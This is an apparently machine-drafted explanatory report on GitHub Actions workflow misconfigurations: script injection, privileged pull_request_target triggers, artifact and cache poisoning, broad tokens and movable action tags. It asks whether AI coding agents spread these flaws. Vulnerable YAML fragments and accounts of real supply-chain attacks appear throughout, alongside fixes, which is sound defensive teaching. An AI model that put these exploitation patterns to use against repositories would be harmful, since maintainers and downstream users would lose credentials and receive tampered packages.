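# AI coding agents and the spread of CI/CD misconfigurations across repositories

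## Automated build pipelines, coding agents and the software supply chain

Continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) is the practice of building, testing and publishing software automatically after each change. When a programmer sends a change to the project's repository, its shared store of code, a service compiles the code, runs the tests and, if they pass, may release a new version. The instructions for these steps are text files in the repository, which people edit like any others. On GitHub, the largest platform for collaborative software development, the built-in CI/CD service is GitHub Actions, and its instruction files are called workflows.

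GitHub launched Actions in November 2019, and within 18 months it had displaced Travis CI as the leading CI/CD tool on the platform. In *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows*, Rostami Mazrae, Decan and colleagues (2026) tracked the workflow files of more than 49,000 public repositories up to August 2025. The median repository had three workflow files, and 7.3% of all the files changed in an average week, mostly through very small edits. Some of these edits now come from coding agents, AI systems that edit files, run commands and propose changes to a repository with some autonomy. In June 2026 the security firm Novee argued that agents repeat the same insecure patterns in workflows, which can spread one mistake to many repositories.

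### One workflow, line by line

The workflow below tests a small software package and then publishes it. It is harmless, and it follows GitHub's security advice.

```yaml
name: Test and publish
on:
  push:
    tags: ["v*"]
permissions:
  contents: read
jobs:
  release:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - name: Fetch the project's code
        uses: actions/checkout@11bd71901bbe5b1630ceea73d27597364c9af683 # v4.2.2
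        with:
          persist-credentials: false
      - run: make test
      - run: make publish
        env:
          REGISTRY_TOKEN: ${{ secrets.REGISTRY_TOKEN }}
```

The file is in `.github/workflows/`, the folder where GitHub looks for workflows. The `name` fields are only labels, and `on` specifies the event that starts a run. Here that event is the push of a tag beginning with "v", which a maintainer uses to mark a finished version. Only people with write access to the repository can push a tag, so a stranger cannot start this workflow. Many other workflows start when somebody opens an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change), and on a public project anybody with a free account can do either.

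The `permissions` lines limit what the job can do with the `GITHUB_TOKEN`, a temporary password that the file doesn't name. GitHub creates the token at the start of every job so that the job can act on the repository. The token works only in the repository that contains the workflow, and it expires when the job ends, or after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines. With `contents: read`, the token lets the job read the code and do nothing else. If the author leaves these lines out, the token gets whatever permissions the repository's settings allow, which may include permission to change the code.

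The `jobs` section contains one job, `release`. GitHub defines a job as a set of steps that execute on the same runner, which is the machine that runs them. `ubuntu-latest` specifies a fresh Linux virtual machine provided by GitHub, though organisations can supply their own runners.

The steps run in order. `uses` calls an action, a reusable component often written by a third party. This one belongs to GitHub and copies the project's code onto the runner. The long string after the @ sign is the SHA, a fixed identifier for one version of the action's code, and referring to an action this way is called pinning. Many authors instead write a short tag such as `@v4`, which is more convenient, but whoever controls the action's repository can later move the tag to different code. The `persist-credentials: false` setting stops the checkout action from leaving the `GITHUB_TOKEN` on the runner's disk.

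The two `run` steps are ordinary shell commands. If the tests fail, the job stops without publishing anything. If they pass, the last step uploads the package to a registry, a public store such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. The upload needs a password, which the maintainer has saved in GitHub's settings as a secret. GitHub fills it in when the step runs. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a workflow can read a secret only if the author explicitly includes it in the file.

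### Why a settings file needs guarding

Workflow files can be short and are written in YAML, a format for settings, so they do not look like programs that anyone would attack. Novee's researchers complained that teams treat workflows as configuration even though workflows run shell commands, log in to cloud accounts, hold signing keys and publish releases. This is a security firm's impression and is not based on a survey, but GitHub's default settings suggest the same attitude. A project can require a designated reviewer to approve any change under `.github/workflows/`, but it has to turn that protection on.

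The workflow file is critical because everything in a job shares one machine. In the example, a malicious library loaded by the tests would run on the same runner that handles the publishing password a minute later. According to GitHub's guidance, a single compromised action would have access to all of the repository's secrets and might be able to use the `GITHUB_TOKEN` to write to the repository. Whoever writes a workflow therefore decides how much access a chain of other people's code will have, usually without reading that code.

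The damage can spread beyond the repository. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term "software supply chain" for the activities that go into software throughout its life, from development onward. CI/CD pipelines are the part of that chain that turns source code into something other people install. If an attacker uploads a package to a registry with the right password, the registry cannot easily distinguish the upload from a legitimate one, and projects that depend on the package will fetch the new version much as they fetched the last.

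Workflows also use other people's components. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows*, describe a 2025 attack on tj-actions/changed-files, a widely used action. The attacker moved its release tags to a malicious commit. Every workflow that referred to the action by tag then executed the attacker's code on its next run, and secrets leaked from thousands of repositories whose own authors had changed nothing.

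*Check your GitHub repos* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a November 2026 campaign in which the security firm Aikido counted 4,837 hijacked GitHub accounts that had opened test pull requests in 61,764 repositories. In more than 1,800 of those repositories, the attacker's script ran and sent out secrets and cloud credentials. Automated publishing then carried the script into a package on Packagist, the PHP registry, and into tagged versions of a Go module, where it was inert because Go builds never run workflow files. The attack began with stolen passwords and did not need a misconfiguration, meaning a workflow setting or pattern that gives outsiders or compromised components more power than intended. A misconfigured workflow can give an outsider much the same access without a stolen password.

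### What happens when someone asks an agent to "add CI"

A developer might give that two-word task to Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's coding agent. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent researches the repository, makes a plan and changes the code on a branch, a parallel copy that leaves the main version unchanged. For this task it would have to work out which language the project uses and how its tests run, then write a new file under `.github/workflows/`. The developer has not mentioned triggers, token permissions or pinning, so the agent decides all three, either by writing a line or by leaving one out.

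Changes on a branch usually reach the main version through a pull request, which shows the changed lines, collects comments and has a button to merge the change. In *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) distinguish five functions of pull requests: integrating changes, letting others review them, recording the reasons for them, recording who proposed and approved what, and giving outsiders a way to contribute. Since March 2026, Copilot has been able to work on a branch without opening a pull request until the developer has reviewed the changes and asks for one, as GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced.

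A new workflow can run before anyone has merged it, because a workflow triggered by pull requests can start on the pull request that adds it. When Copilot pushes changes to a pull request, GitHub therefore holds back workflow runs by default until a person approves them. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells reviewers to be especially alert to changes in `.github/workflows/`. Where a repository requires pull request approvals, the approval of the person who gave Copilot the task does not count, so someone else must review the pull request. But a project can let workflows run without approval, and many small projects have no second person to review changes.

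In the data behind *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests that projects merged without any review fell from over 50% in the spring of 2025 to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the steady human figure of about 14%. But many reviews involve no person. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares agents' and people's pull requests within the same repositories. Of the agents' pull requests that received a review, 57.63% were reviewed by AI agents alone and only 8.08% by people alone. For people's own pull requests, the share reviewed by agents alone was 52.93%. Maintainers may also read changes without commenting, which neither set of figures includes.

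### Three roles of AI

AI now writes pipeline configurations, runs as a component within pipelines and inspects pipelines for problems, and arguments about "AI in CI/CD" often shift between these roles.

Novee's claim concerns agents that write workflow files. The best count so far comes from *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026), which examined about 33,600 pull requests by five agents on GitHub. Of these, 2,383, or about one in fourteen, changed CI/CD files. Those files made up about 1.1% of all the files the agents changed. The paper's headline figure of 3.25% covers every YAML file, and most of those have nothing to do with CI/CD. Projects merged 67.77% of the pull requests that touched CI/CD, against 71.80% of the rest, and workflow runs succeeded about equally often in both groups. Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their other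 code. These results are weak evidence about security, since a workflow with far more access than it needs passes its tests just as well as a careful one.

A different kind of agent runs inside the workflow, as one of its steps. Such an agentic workflow might start an agent whenever someone opens an issue and have it read and sort the text. In *GHAgentCI*, Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026) searched the workflow histories of some 196,000 active repositories and found such integrations, past or present, in 6,345 of them. At the latest count, the main tasks were reviewing changes (38.4%) and sorting issues (34.4%), and only 5.7% of the workflows had the agent implement anything. The researchers inferred these tasks from the files and do not present them as ground truth. Their dataset also does not record whether a person or an agent wrote each workflow, which is a separate question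 from whether the workflow runs an agent.

AI agents also search workflows for flaws. Novee used them for its own scan, and so did Wiz (2026), a security company owned by Google. Wiz's Red Agent, an autonomous testing tool, scanned the public repositories of the data company Snowflake under Snowflake's disclosure programme. It found a workflow that started whenever anyone opened an issue and pasted the issue's title straight into a shell command. The flaw went live on 18 June 2026. By 23 June the agent had used it to obtain a working password, and Snowflake repaired the workflow the same day.

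Wiz also wrote that an AI had created the flaw, because the merged change listed GitHub's Copilot Autofix, a tool that proposes fixes, among its co-authors. The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* (2026) recounts how this claim was discredited within hours. Copilot had changed a different file, and the unsafe lines came from a commit (a single saved change) that GitHub attributes to a Snowflake engineer. When the pull request was merged, GitHub combined all its commits into one, which kept the co-author line. Wiz corrected its post on 17 August to say it was unclear whether AI had assisted with the change. Wiz and GitHub still disagree about whether Copilot had checked the change and passed it.

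The case also matters because research on agent-authored changes depends on traces of this kind. In practice, researchers treat a commit or pull request as agent-authored when it carries evidence that it came from an agent, such as a co-author line, a description or an account name. The attributions in Ghaleb's data held up in 94% of manual checks, which is good enough for counting pull requests but a weaker basis for saying who wrote a particular line. A developer who has an agent draft a workflow and commits it under their own name may leave no trace of the agent.

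### More often, or only faster?

Novee's argument contains two claims that need separate evidence. Do agents add flawed workflows more often than people do, that is, in a larger share of the workflows they write? And do they add them faster, because they write more? The number of flawed workflows is the number written multiplied by the share with a flaw, so the answers can differ. If people got 10 workflows in every 100 wrong and agents only 7, agents that wrote 200 in the time people wrote 100 would still leave more flawed ones behind, 14 against 10. (The numbers are invented.)

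No published study appears to compare the two shares for workflows directly. The closest evidence is about code in general, where agents did better than people. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) covers 37,623 pull requests made between December 2024 and July 2025 by five commercial agents and a matched group of people. The odds that a change contained a security smell, a pattern that often signals a weakness, were 0.63 times as high for agents as for people. Most of the difference came from fewer hard-coded passwords and fewer commands that execute text as code. The result may not hold for workflows, where the typical mistake is an over-generous permission or a missing line, or for current agents, since those in the sample are well out of date.

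The use of coding agents has clearly grown quickly. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate by Robbes and colleagues that 22.20% to 28.66% of more than 120,000 repositories had adopted coding agents by February 2026, and GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. It is less clear whether the number of workflows has grown at a similar rate. Rostami Mazrae and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that AI coding tools affect how often people create and edit workflows. Their data end in August 2025, before much of the growth in agent use, so the finding is a reason to doubt that the effect was large early on but is weak evidence about 2026.

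Nearly all of these figures come from public GitHub repositories, often the more active or popular ones. *GHAgentCI* leaves out projects with fewer than 300 commits, and small projects may well use agents differently. Pull requests are also becoming a less complete record of development. Treude and Baltes point out that reviews done in a conversation with an agent leave no comments on the pull request, and that projects which turn pull requests off disappear from new samples. Private repositories, where companies keep most of their own code, are little studied, as are other CI/CD services. In Ghaleb's sample, 96.77% of CI/CD changes concerned GitHub Actions and only six changes concerned GitLab CI, but every project was hosted on GitHub. Novee claims, according to SecurityWeek, that any workflow management system is susceptible to the weakness it describes, but the flaws it reported were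 all in GitHub Actions files.

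## The workflow misconfigurations that recur

The two most dangerous workflow flaws were publicly known by 2021, before coding agents wrote many workflows. *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026) traces both to 2021 warnings from the GitHub Security Lab, GitHub's vulnerability research team. A workflow with either flaw usually passes its tests and publishes releases normally, and the problem appears only when an outsider supplies the input.

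### Script injection

Suppose a project logs the title of every new issue. The first fragment shows the obvious but unsafe way to do this, and the second shows a safe way.

```yaml
# Vulnerable
on: issues
jobs:
  log:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - run: echo "New issue: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}"
```

```yaml
# Corrected
on: issues
permissions: {}
jobs:
  log:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
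    steps:
      - env:
          TITLE: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
        run: echo "New issue: $TITLE"
```

GitHub replaces a `${{ }}` expression with its value. In the vulnerable version, GitHub pastes the title into the command and saves the result as a small script before starting the shell. Nothing in the script marks which characters came from the maintainer. If the title contains a quotation mark, it closes the quotation the maintainer opened, and the shell may read the rest of the title as further commands. The maintainer's quotes therefore don't protect the workflow. Escaping the text later in the script doesn't help either, because the title is already part of the program by then.

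In the corrected version, GitHub puts the title in an environment variable, a named value stored separately from the script. The shell reads the script first and then fetches the title as plain text. The double quotes around `$TITLE` keep the shell from splitting the title into separate words. Writing `${{ env.TITLE }}` in the command would reintroduce the flaw, because GitHub would again paste the title in before the shell starts.

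GitHub (2023) warned that JavaScript inside a workflow is open to the same injection as shell commands. Instead of using untrusted text in an inline script, GitHub prefers passing it as an argument to a JavaScript action, which never builds a command out of it. Workflow authors also have to recognise which values strangers control. Besides the obvious titles and comments, GitHub lists branch names and email addresses, and a valid branch name can contain quotation marks and semicolons.

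Anyone who can set the value can run commands in the job, with the job's token and any secrets it uses. The Snowflake workflow that Wiz's tool exploited had this flaw in how it handled an issue title. In April 2026 an attacker exploited the same flaw through a comment to attack the Python package elementary-data. Fiedler and Larson (2026) recount in *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* that the project's workflow put comment text directly into a shell script and ran with a token that could write to the repository. The attacker used one crafted comment to commit a malicious file and push a release tag. The project's own pipeline then published the result to PyPI, so the attacker did not need to steal a publishing password.

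### Privileged triggers that run outsiders' code

Most open-source projects want to test a contributor's change before merging it, which means running a stranger's code. GitHub's ordinary trigger for this, `pull_request`, limits the risk by giving the job a read-only token and no secrets when the change comes from a fork, a contributor's own copy of the repository. These restrictions also prevent harmless chores such as labelling the pull request, so in 2020 GitHub added `pull_request_target`, which responds to the same events but gives the job access to secrets and a token that can write.

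GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains why the newer trigger is safe with its default settings. The workflow file and the code fetched by the checkout step both come from the project's default branch, so nothing the contributor wrote runs. The flaw arises when an author overrides these defaults, often because the tests need a secret to reach a private package registry.

```yaml
# Vulnerable
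on: pull_request_target
jobs:
  check:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - name: Fetch the pull request
        uses: actions/checkout@v6
        with:
          ref: ${{ github.event.pull_request.head.sha }}
      - run: npm install && npm test
```

```yaml
# Corrected
on: pull_request
permissions:
  contents: read
jobs:
  check:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - name: Fetch the pull request
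        uses: actions/checkout@3d3c42e5aac5ba805825da76410c181273ba90b1 # v7.0.1
        with:
          persist-credentials: false
      - run: npm install && npm test
```

The `ref` line makes the checkout step fetch the contributor's version. Copying these files is harmless by itself, but `npm install` and `npm test` on the next line both run commands that a contributor can write into the project's package file. Anyone with a GitHub account can open such a pull request, and the commands run with the project's credentials. Security researchers call this a "pwn request".

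Leaving secrets out of a workflow file does not make the workflow safe, because the `GITHUB_TOKEN` is present whether or not the file references it. *GitHub Actions is a trap* (2026) cites the GitHub Security Lab's answer that such a workflow is still vulnerable.

For most workflows, the fix is to go back to `pull_request` and do without the secret. A job that needs privileges but not the contributor's code, like the labelling job, can keep `pull_request_target` and drop the checkout. Some jobs need both, so the workflow's author has to make sure the fetched files are never executed. This is hard because a configuration file can itself start commands.

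GitHub has fixed parts of this in stages. Until December 2025, the workflow file could come from any branch the pull request targeted, including an old one with a vulnerable copy. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announced that the file would always come from the default branch. On 18 June 2026, GitHub (2026) released version 7 of its checkout action, which refuses to fetch a fork's pull request code in a `pull_request_target` workflow, and scheduled the same change to older supported versions for 16 July. The vulnerable fragment above should now fail at its first step when the pull request comes from a fork.

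The refusal covers only GitHub's checkout action. It doesn't block a workflow that fetches the same code with `git` or GitHub's command-line tool, or one that starts on `issue_comment`, the trigger for new comments, which some projects use to let people start tests by typing "/test" under a pull request. A workflow author can also turn off the refusal with the input `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout`, which GitHub named so that reviewers would notice it.

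GitHub then announced a blunter measure in *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026), which set that date for blocking the trigger in all public repositories unless a policy explicitly allows it. Private repositories are exempt.

### Flaws of composition

When a job needs both an outside contributor's code and privileges such as secrets or a writable token, the usual advice is to split it into two workflows. In the arrangement GitHub Security Lab describes, the first workflow starts on `pull_request` and tests the contributor's code without secrets. When it finishes, a second starts on `workflow_run`, a trigger that can provide secrets and a writable token, and posts the result. The first workflow uploads the files the second needs as a bundle called an artifact, which the second downloads.

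Either workflow would pass a review on its own, because the first runs untrusted code without privileges worth stealing and the second has privileges but contains only the maintainers' own commands. Whether the pair is safe depends on what the second workflow does with the bundle, which in the fragment below includes the file `summarise.sh`.

```yaml
# Second workflow, vulnerable
on:
  workflow_run:
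    workflows: ["Test"]
    types: [completed]
permissions:
  actions: read
  pull-requests: write
jobs:
  report:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/download-artifact@v4
        with:
          name: results
          run-id: ${{ github.event.workflow_run.id }}
          github-token: ${{ github.token }}
      - run: bash summarise.sh
```

```yaml
# Second workflow, corrected steps (pin the action as well)
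      - uses: actions/download-artifact@v4
        with:
          name: results
          path: ${{ runner.temp }}/results
          run-id: ${{ github.event.workflow_run.id }}
          github-token: ${{ github.token }}
      - env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
        run: |
          number="$(cat "$RUNNER_TEMP/results/number.txt")"
          [[ "$number" =~ ^[0-9]+$ ]] || exit 1
          gh pr comment "$number" --repo "$GITHUB_REPOSITORY" --body "Tests finished"
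```

The contributor's code ran in the first workflow, so the contributor may have written every file in the bundle, including the script. The corrected version unpacks the bundle in a separate folder, executes none of it, and reads only the pull request number from it. It stops if that value contains anything but digits. A dishonest contributor can still supply the number of someone else's pull request, which puts the comment in the wrong place but gives nobody access to anything.

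Sonar, a company that makes code-checking tools, also recommends the split but tells authors not to let the privileged workflow process any input from the untrusted one. Taken literally, that is hard to follow, because the privileged workflow usually needs information from the untrusted one. The Security Lab's rule, to treat that information as untrusted, is more workable.

Workflows can also affect each other through the cache of downloaded libraries and build files that GitHub shares between runs, even when neither workflow file mentions the other. According to Houwing, the researcher Adnan Khan showed in 2024 that a workflow with a read-only token and no secrets could poison that cache and so attack a release workflow. In December of that year, attackers opened a pull request against Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library, from a branch whose name contained commands. A workflow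 pasted the name into a shell line, which let the attackers poison the cache. The release workflow later restored the poisoned files and built two malicious versions of the package. Two more followed, uploaded with a PyPI token that nobody had revoked. By default, workflows on `pull_request_target` can now read the default branch's cache but not write to it, though an author can opt out.

*Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) describes an earlier case, in the Azure Karpenter Provider in August 2024. A pull request started a chain of workflows that passed along a reference to code in an untrusted fork. A privileged workflow at the end of the chain fetched and ran that code, exposing its credentials.

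Novee's June 2026 warning centres on this kind of flaw. In SecurityWeek's *Exploitable CI/CD Vulnerabilities Expose Millions of Repositories to Hijacking*, the firm argues that "every individual piece is working as designed" and that the weakness arises only when the pieces are combined. This describes the artifact and cache cases well, but it is less accurate for the command injection that Novee also reports, which a careful reader can often spot in a single line.

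### Missing or broad token permissions

If a workflow has no `permissions` lines, the repository's settings determine what its `GITHUB_TOKEN` can do, and those settings depend partly on the repository's age. At first, every workflow's token could read and write almost everything in its repository. Houwing notes that GitHub made the token read-only by default in February 2023, but only for new organisations and repositories. Owners of existing ones had to opt in.

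The same workflow file can be harmless in one repository and dangerous in another. If a developer or an agent copies a workflow without `permissions` lines from a repository created in 2025 into one created in 2020, the job may gain write access even though the file is unchanged.

```yaml
# Vulnerable
permissions: write-all
```

```yaml
# Corrected
permissions: {}
jobs:
  label:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
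    permissions:
      pull-requests: write
```

The empty braces remove every permission, and the job then gets back the one it needs. *Lock your GitHub Actions* (van Kemenade, 2026) uses the same empty setting for a workflow that only checks code style. GitHub suggests a slightly looser default of read access to the repository's contents, with individual jobs given more as required.

A broad token helps an attacker only if they can already run code in the job, for example through an injected title or a malicious library. The token's permissions then determine how much damage they can do with it. With a read-only token, the elementary-data attacker could not have committed a file or pushed a tag. Restricting the token does not protect other credentials, so a job with `permissions: {}` that also holds a cloud password can still lose the password.

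### Credentials left on disk

By default, GitHub's checkout action saves the job's token on the runner's disk so that later `git` commands can authenticate. Few jobs need this after the first step, but a request to change the default has been open since 2021, according to *GitHub Actions is a trap*.

```yaml
# Vulnerable
- uses: actions/checkout@v7
- run: make build
```

```yaml
# Corrected (pin the action as well)
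- uses: actions/checkout@v7
  with:
    persist-credentials: false
- run: make build
```

Any program that runs later in the job can read the saved token. *Audit Rules*, the documentation of the workflow scanner zizmor, warned in March 2025 that a later step might also accidentally include the token in a public artifact. Since version 6, the checkout action has kept the token outside the working folder, so an upload of that folder no longer includes it. Houwing mentions that researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found tokens in artifacts from projects belonging to Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division. A leaked `GITHUB_TOKEN` stops working when its job ends, but other credentials in an artifact may last much longer.

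Turning the setting off removes the easiest copy of the token, but any action in the job can still get the token directly from GitHub. Ma and colleagues found that maintainers usually fix this flaw in the same commit as broad permissions and unpinned actions. They argue that the fix is incomplete until all three are fixed, because a workflow with pinned actions and a saved token still leaks the token.

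### Actions referenced by movable tags

When a workflow calls an action by a tag such as `@v4`, GitHub fetches the commit the tag points to at the time of each run. Maintainers move such tags to deliver fixes without users having to edit their workflow files.

The earlier of the two large cases is the March 2025 attack on tj-actions/changed-files, in which an attacker moved the action's release tags to malicious code. The attack began upstream, with the compromise of another action, reviewdog/action-setup. Houwing writes that this most likely exposed the access token of the tj-actions project's bot. Fares and colleagues estimate that the attack affected tens of thousands of workflows, none of which had pinned the action.

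In May 2026 attackers did much the same to actions-cool/issues-helper. The Hacker News, citing the security firm StepSecurity, reported that they had moved every existing tag to a commit outside the action's normal history. The new code downloaded a JavaScript runtime, searched for credentials in the memory of the process that runs the job, and sent what it found to a server the attackers controlled. Setting `persist-credentials: false` would not have stopped this, because the code read credentials from memory. StepSecurity found the same code behind 15 tags of a second action, maintain-one-comment. The server's address had also appeared in attacks on npm packages. The head of threat intelligence at the security firm Socket considered the incidents related but was still unsure how the attackers first got in.

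In both attacks, workflows pinned to a good commit were unaffected. Moving a tag doesn't change which code these workflows run, because they identify the commit by its SHA, a hash of its contents. An attacker could put different code behind the same SHA only by constructing a second commit with an identical hash, which GitHub treats as the remaining theoretical risk.

```yaml
# Vulnerable
- uses: actions/checkout@v7
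```

```yaml
# Corrected
- uses: actions/checkout@3d3c42e5aac5ba805825da76410c181273ba90b1 # v7.0.1
```

Pinning an action to a full commit SHA does not prove that the commit is trustworthy. In 2023 the security company Chainguard showed that a workflow can refer to a commit in somebody's fork as if it belonged to the original action. Because of these "impostor commits", GitHub tells workflow authors to check that a SHA comes from the action's own repository. An author or coding agent that pastes in a plausible SHA without checking it has pinned the action but could still be running code from a fork.

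Pinning also leaves a gap, because a pinned action may itself call other actions by tag. In October 2026 GitHub (2026) made a second method, the lockfile, generally available. The workflow keeps its readable tags, and a separate file, `.github/workflows/actions.lock`, records the exact commit for each action and for the actions nested inside it. GitHub runs the recorded commits even if the tags move. A workflow gets this protection only once its owner adds it to the lockfile, so a reader can no longer tell from the workflow alone whether `@v7.0.1` is fixed or movable. If someone copies the workflow into another project without a matching lock entry, the tags in the copy are movable.

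Neither method ensures that the code it freezes is safe, and freezing can delay security improvements. GitHub scheduled its safer checkout behaviour for older versions in July. Workflows that used a floating tag such as `@v4` were due to get it automatically, while those pinned to a SHA had to wait for someone to update them. Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, can propose newer versions of pinned actions but does not raise security alerts for those pinned by SHA.

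### Which flaws are most urgent

The Apache Software Foundation's *Important Security Information for GitHub Actions* rates `pull_request_target` as a critical risk when misconfigured and `workflow_run` as a high one. Those ratings apply to triggers, whereas this section ranks flaws by what an attacker needs beforehand and what the attacker gains. The ranking is based on how the flaws work, not on a count of losses.

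| Rank | Misconfiguration | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Script injection, on a privileged trigger open to strangers | A free account and one title, comment or branch name | Commands in the job, with its token and secrets |
| 1 | Privileged trigger that runs a fork's code | A free account and one pull request | The same |
| 2 | Privileged workflow that uses another's output unchecked | A free account and an understanding of how the workflows connect | The privileged workflow's token and secrets |
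| 3 | Action referenced by a movable tag | Control of the action's repository | Code in every workflow that uses the tag |
| 4 | Broad token permissions | Code already running in the job | Write access to the repository |
| 4 | Credentials left on disk | Code in the job or, with older checkout versions, an artifact that contains them | The job's token, until the job ends |

An outsider can exploit a script injection vulnerability within minutes of finding it, so it should be fixed the same day. An unpinned action is harmless unless the action's own repository is compromised, and most never will be. But its users can't control when that happens and may get no warning, and a single compromise reaches many projects at once. Pinning is therefore worth doing everywhere, on an ordinary schedule, starting with the workflows that publish releases.

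A workflow's trigger can change how serious a misconfiguration is. An injectable line in a `pull_request` workflow gives a fork's author very little, because that author can already run any code there, with a read-only token and no secrets. A tool or reviewer that reports the line without checking the trigger will overstate the danger. A self-hosted runner can increase the danger. GitHub wipes its own machines after each job, but a company's self-hosted runner may not be wiped, and GitHub warns that untrusted code can compromise such a machine persistently. It therefore advises against using self-hosted runners for public repositories in almost all cases, because there even a plain `pull_request` workflow can give a stranger lasting access to the machine.

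## Why a coding agent writes an insecure workflow

A developer who asks an agent to "add CI" leaves it to choose the trigger, token permissions and pinning. GitHub documents a safe choice for each, but the agent may still make an unsafe one because its model learned from public workflows, many of which are insecure. It may also copy an insecure pattern from code already in the repository, or it might edit a safe workflow and delete the part that made it safe. No published study seems to compare how often each of these happens in workflows, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

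### Habits learned from public workflows

Models learn to write workflows largely from existing ones, many of which are insecure. Datadog Security Labs (2026), the research group of a monitoring software vendor, reported that 38% of organisations had at least one GitHub Actions workflow that was vulnerable to script injection or used a dangerous trigger. A company with hundreds of workflows counts toward that figure even if only one is insecure.

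The injection flaw looks much rarer when counted by file. The dataset for Argus, a static scanner for workflows, contains 2,778,483 workflow files collected in late 2022, and somebody confirmed a vulnerability by hand in 7,640 of them, or about one in 360. The true share must be higher, since no scanner finds everything, but a model that imitated the average public workflow would still seldom write an injectable line. It would be more likely to write one when asked for a workflow that handles issue titles or comments, because the injectable examples are in workflows of that kind. It would also very often call actions by a movable tag, as is usual in public workflows.

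Zhang, Cherupattamoolayil and colleagues (2024), in *On the effectiveness of Large Language Models for GitHub Workflows*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Meta's CodeLlama and Hugging Face's open model StarChat. They turned real workflows from the Argus collection into written requests and had the models write the workflows from them. The requests came in five levels of detail, from just the workflow's name, trigger and list of jobs to a description of every step. The final test covered 2,660 workflows, 20 for each of 133 combinations of size and structure.

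The researchers ran each model as released, with either no example or one example in the request. They also ran a version that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on several thousand real workflows. They scanned the output with Argus, which follows text supplied by outsiders through a workflow and reports where it ends up in a command. The table shows how many workflows Argus flagged, excluding those with syntax errors.

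| Version of the model | GPT-3.5 | CodeLlama | StarChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released, no example | 21 | 26 | 42 |
| As released, one example | 10 | 35 | 51 |
| Fine-tuned | 66 | 213 | 252 |
| Total | 97 | 274 | 345 |

The fine-tuned models account for nearly three quarters of the flagged workflows. This may be because they produced more workflows with valid syntax, which made more of them eligible for the count, and because their output was closer to real workflows, which handle titles and branch names. The study's design doesn't quite support the conclusion that the models learned bad habits from extra training on real workflows, since the examples of good output had no known vulnerability and vulnerable workflows appeared only as exercises in spotting flaws. Zhang and colleagues don't report the number of valid workflows behind each count, so the rates can't be compared, and they had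 no group of people writing the same workflows.

The requests also specified the trigger, so the models had no opportunity to choose `pull_request_target` where `pull_request` would have been enough. A request to "add CI" leaves that decision, among others, to the model. Argus checks for command injection and ignores most of the other flaws in the previous section. The paper includes two workflows by the fine-tuned CodeLlama, and both reference actions by movable tags, which did not affect the results in the table.

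The insecure workflows seem to have done what was requested. The researchers checked 270 workflows by hand, and all 90 from GPT-3.5 fulfilled the request.

All three models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Newer tests of workflow generation mostly measure other things. *Can LLMs Write CI?* (2025) compared six models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on how closely their workflows resembled real ones and on their common errors. *FLOWSTEP* (2026) has five models predict individual workflow steps and treats the step a person originally wrote as the correct answer. *Doc2CI* (2026) examines generated configurations for several CI services. None of them seems to have repeated the Argus count with current models.

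*DynaCI* (Ditty, Chavan and colleagues, 2026), the most elaborate of the new tools, records what happens when a developer builds and tests a project on their own machine, drafts a workflow from that record, and has a language model refine it. On 50 popular Python projects, 56% of the resulting workflows had everything the project needed, whereas every workflow from two older tools needed changes. The paper's three research questions cover similarity to the project's existing workflow, cost, and missing functions, but not security.

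Similarity to an existing workflow is a poor measure of security. BLEU, a common similarity score, measures how many short runs of words the generated text shares with the original. If the original has no `permissions` lines and calls `actions/checkout@v4`, a generated workflow that adds `contents: read` and pins the action to a commit hash would score lower than one that repeats the original's omissions. Nobody has shown that the companies behind commercial agents train on such scores, but a researcher who relies on them can't tell whether a model has become more or less likely to write insecure workflows.

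DynaCI's design has a related gap. It leaves out workflow settings that have no counterpart on the developer's machine, unless the workflow needs them to run. Token permissions have no such counterpart, and a test job usually runs without stating them, so the first draft would seem to omit them, though the language model might add them later.

The claim that agents write insecure workflows out of learned habit therefore rests on a plausible mechanism and one old test of a single flaw. Researchers could easily run a better test by giving current agents a few hundred ordinary requests that don't specify a trigger, scanning the resulting workflows for every flaw in the previous section, and having experienced developers do the same tasks for comparison.

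### Copying from the rest of the repository

The evidence for copying is much better, although it comes from application code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same programming task in versions of a repository that differed only in how secure the existing code was, so any difference in the results would be caused by that code.

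The researchers' first experiment used 96 tasks, made up of 24 small web services in each of four programming languages. The agent had to write a new service in a folder beside up to five finished ones, which it didn't need because each service worked independently. The researchers had built a secure and an insecure version of every neighbouring service, and the two behaved alike in normal use. An attempt succeeded only if the new service did its job and withstood a set of scripted attacks, such as a request designed to read files outside the permitted folder.

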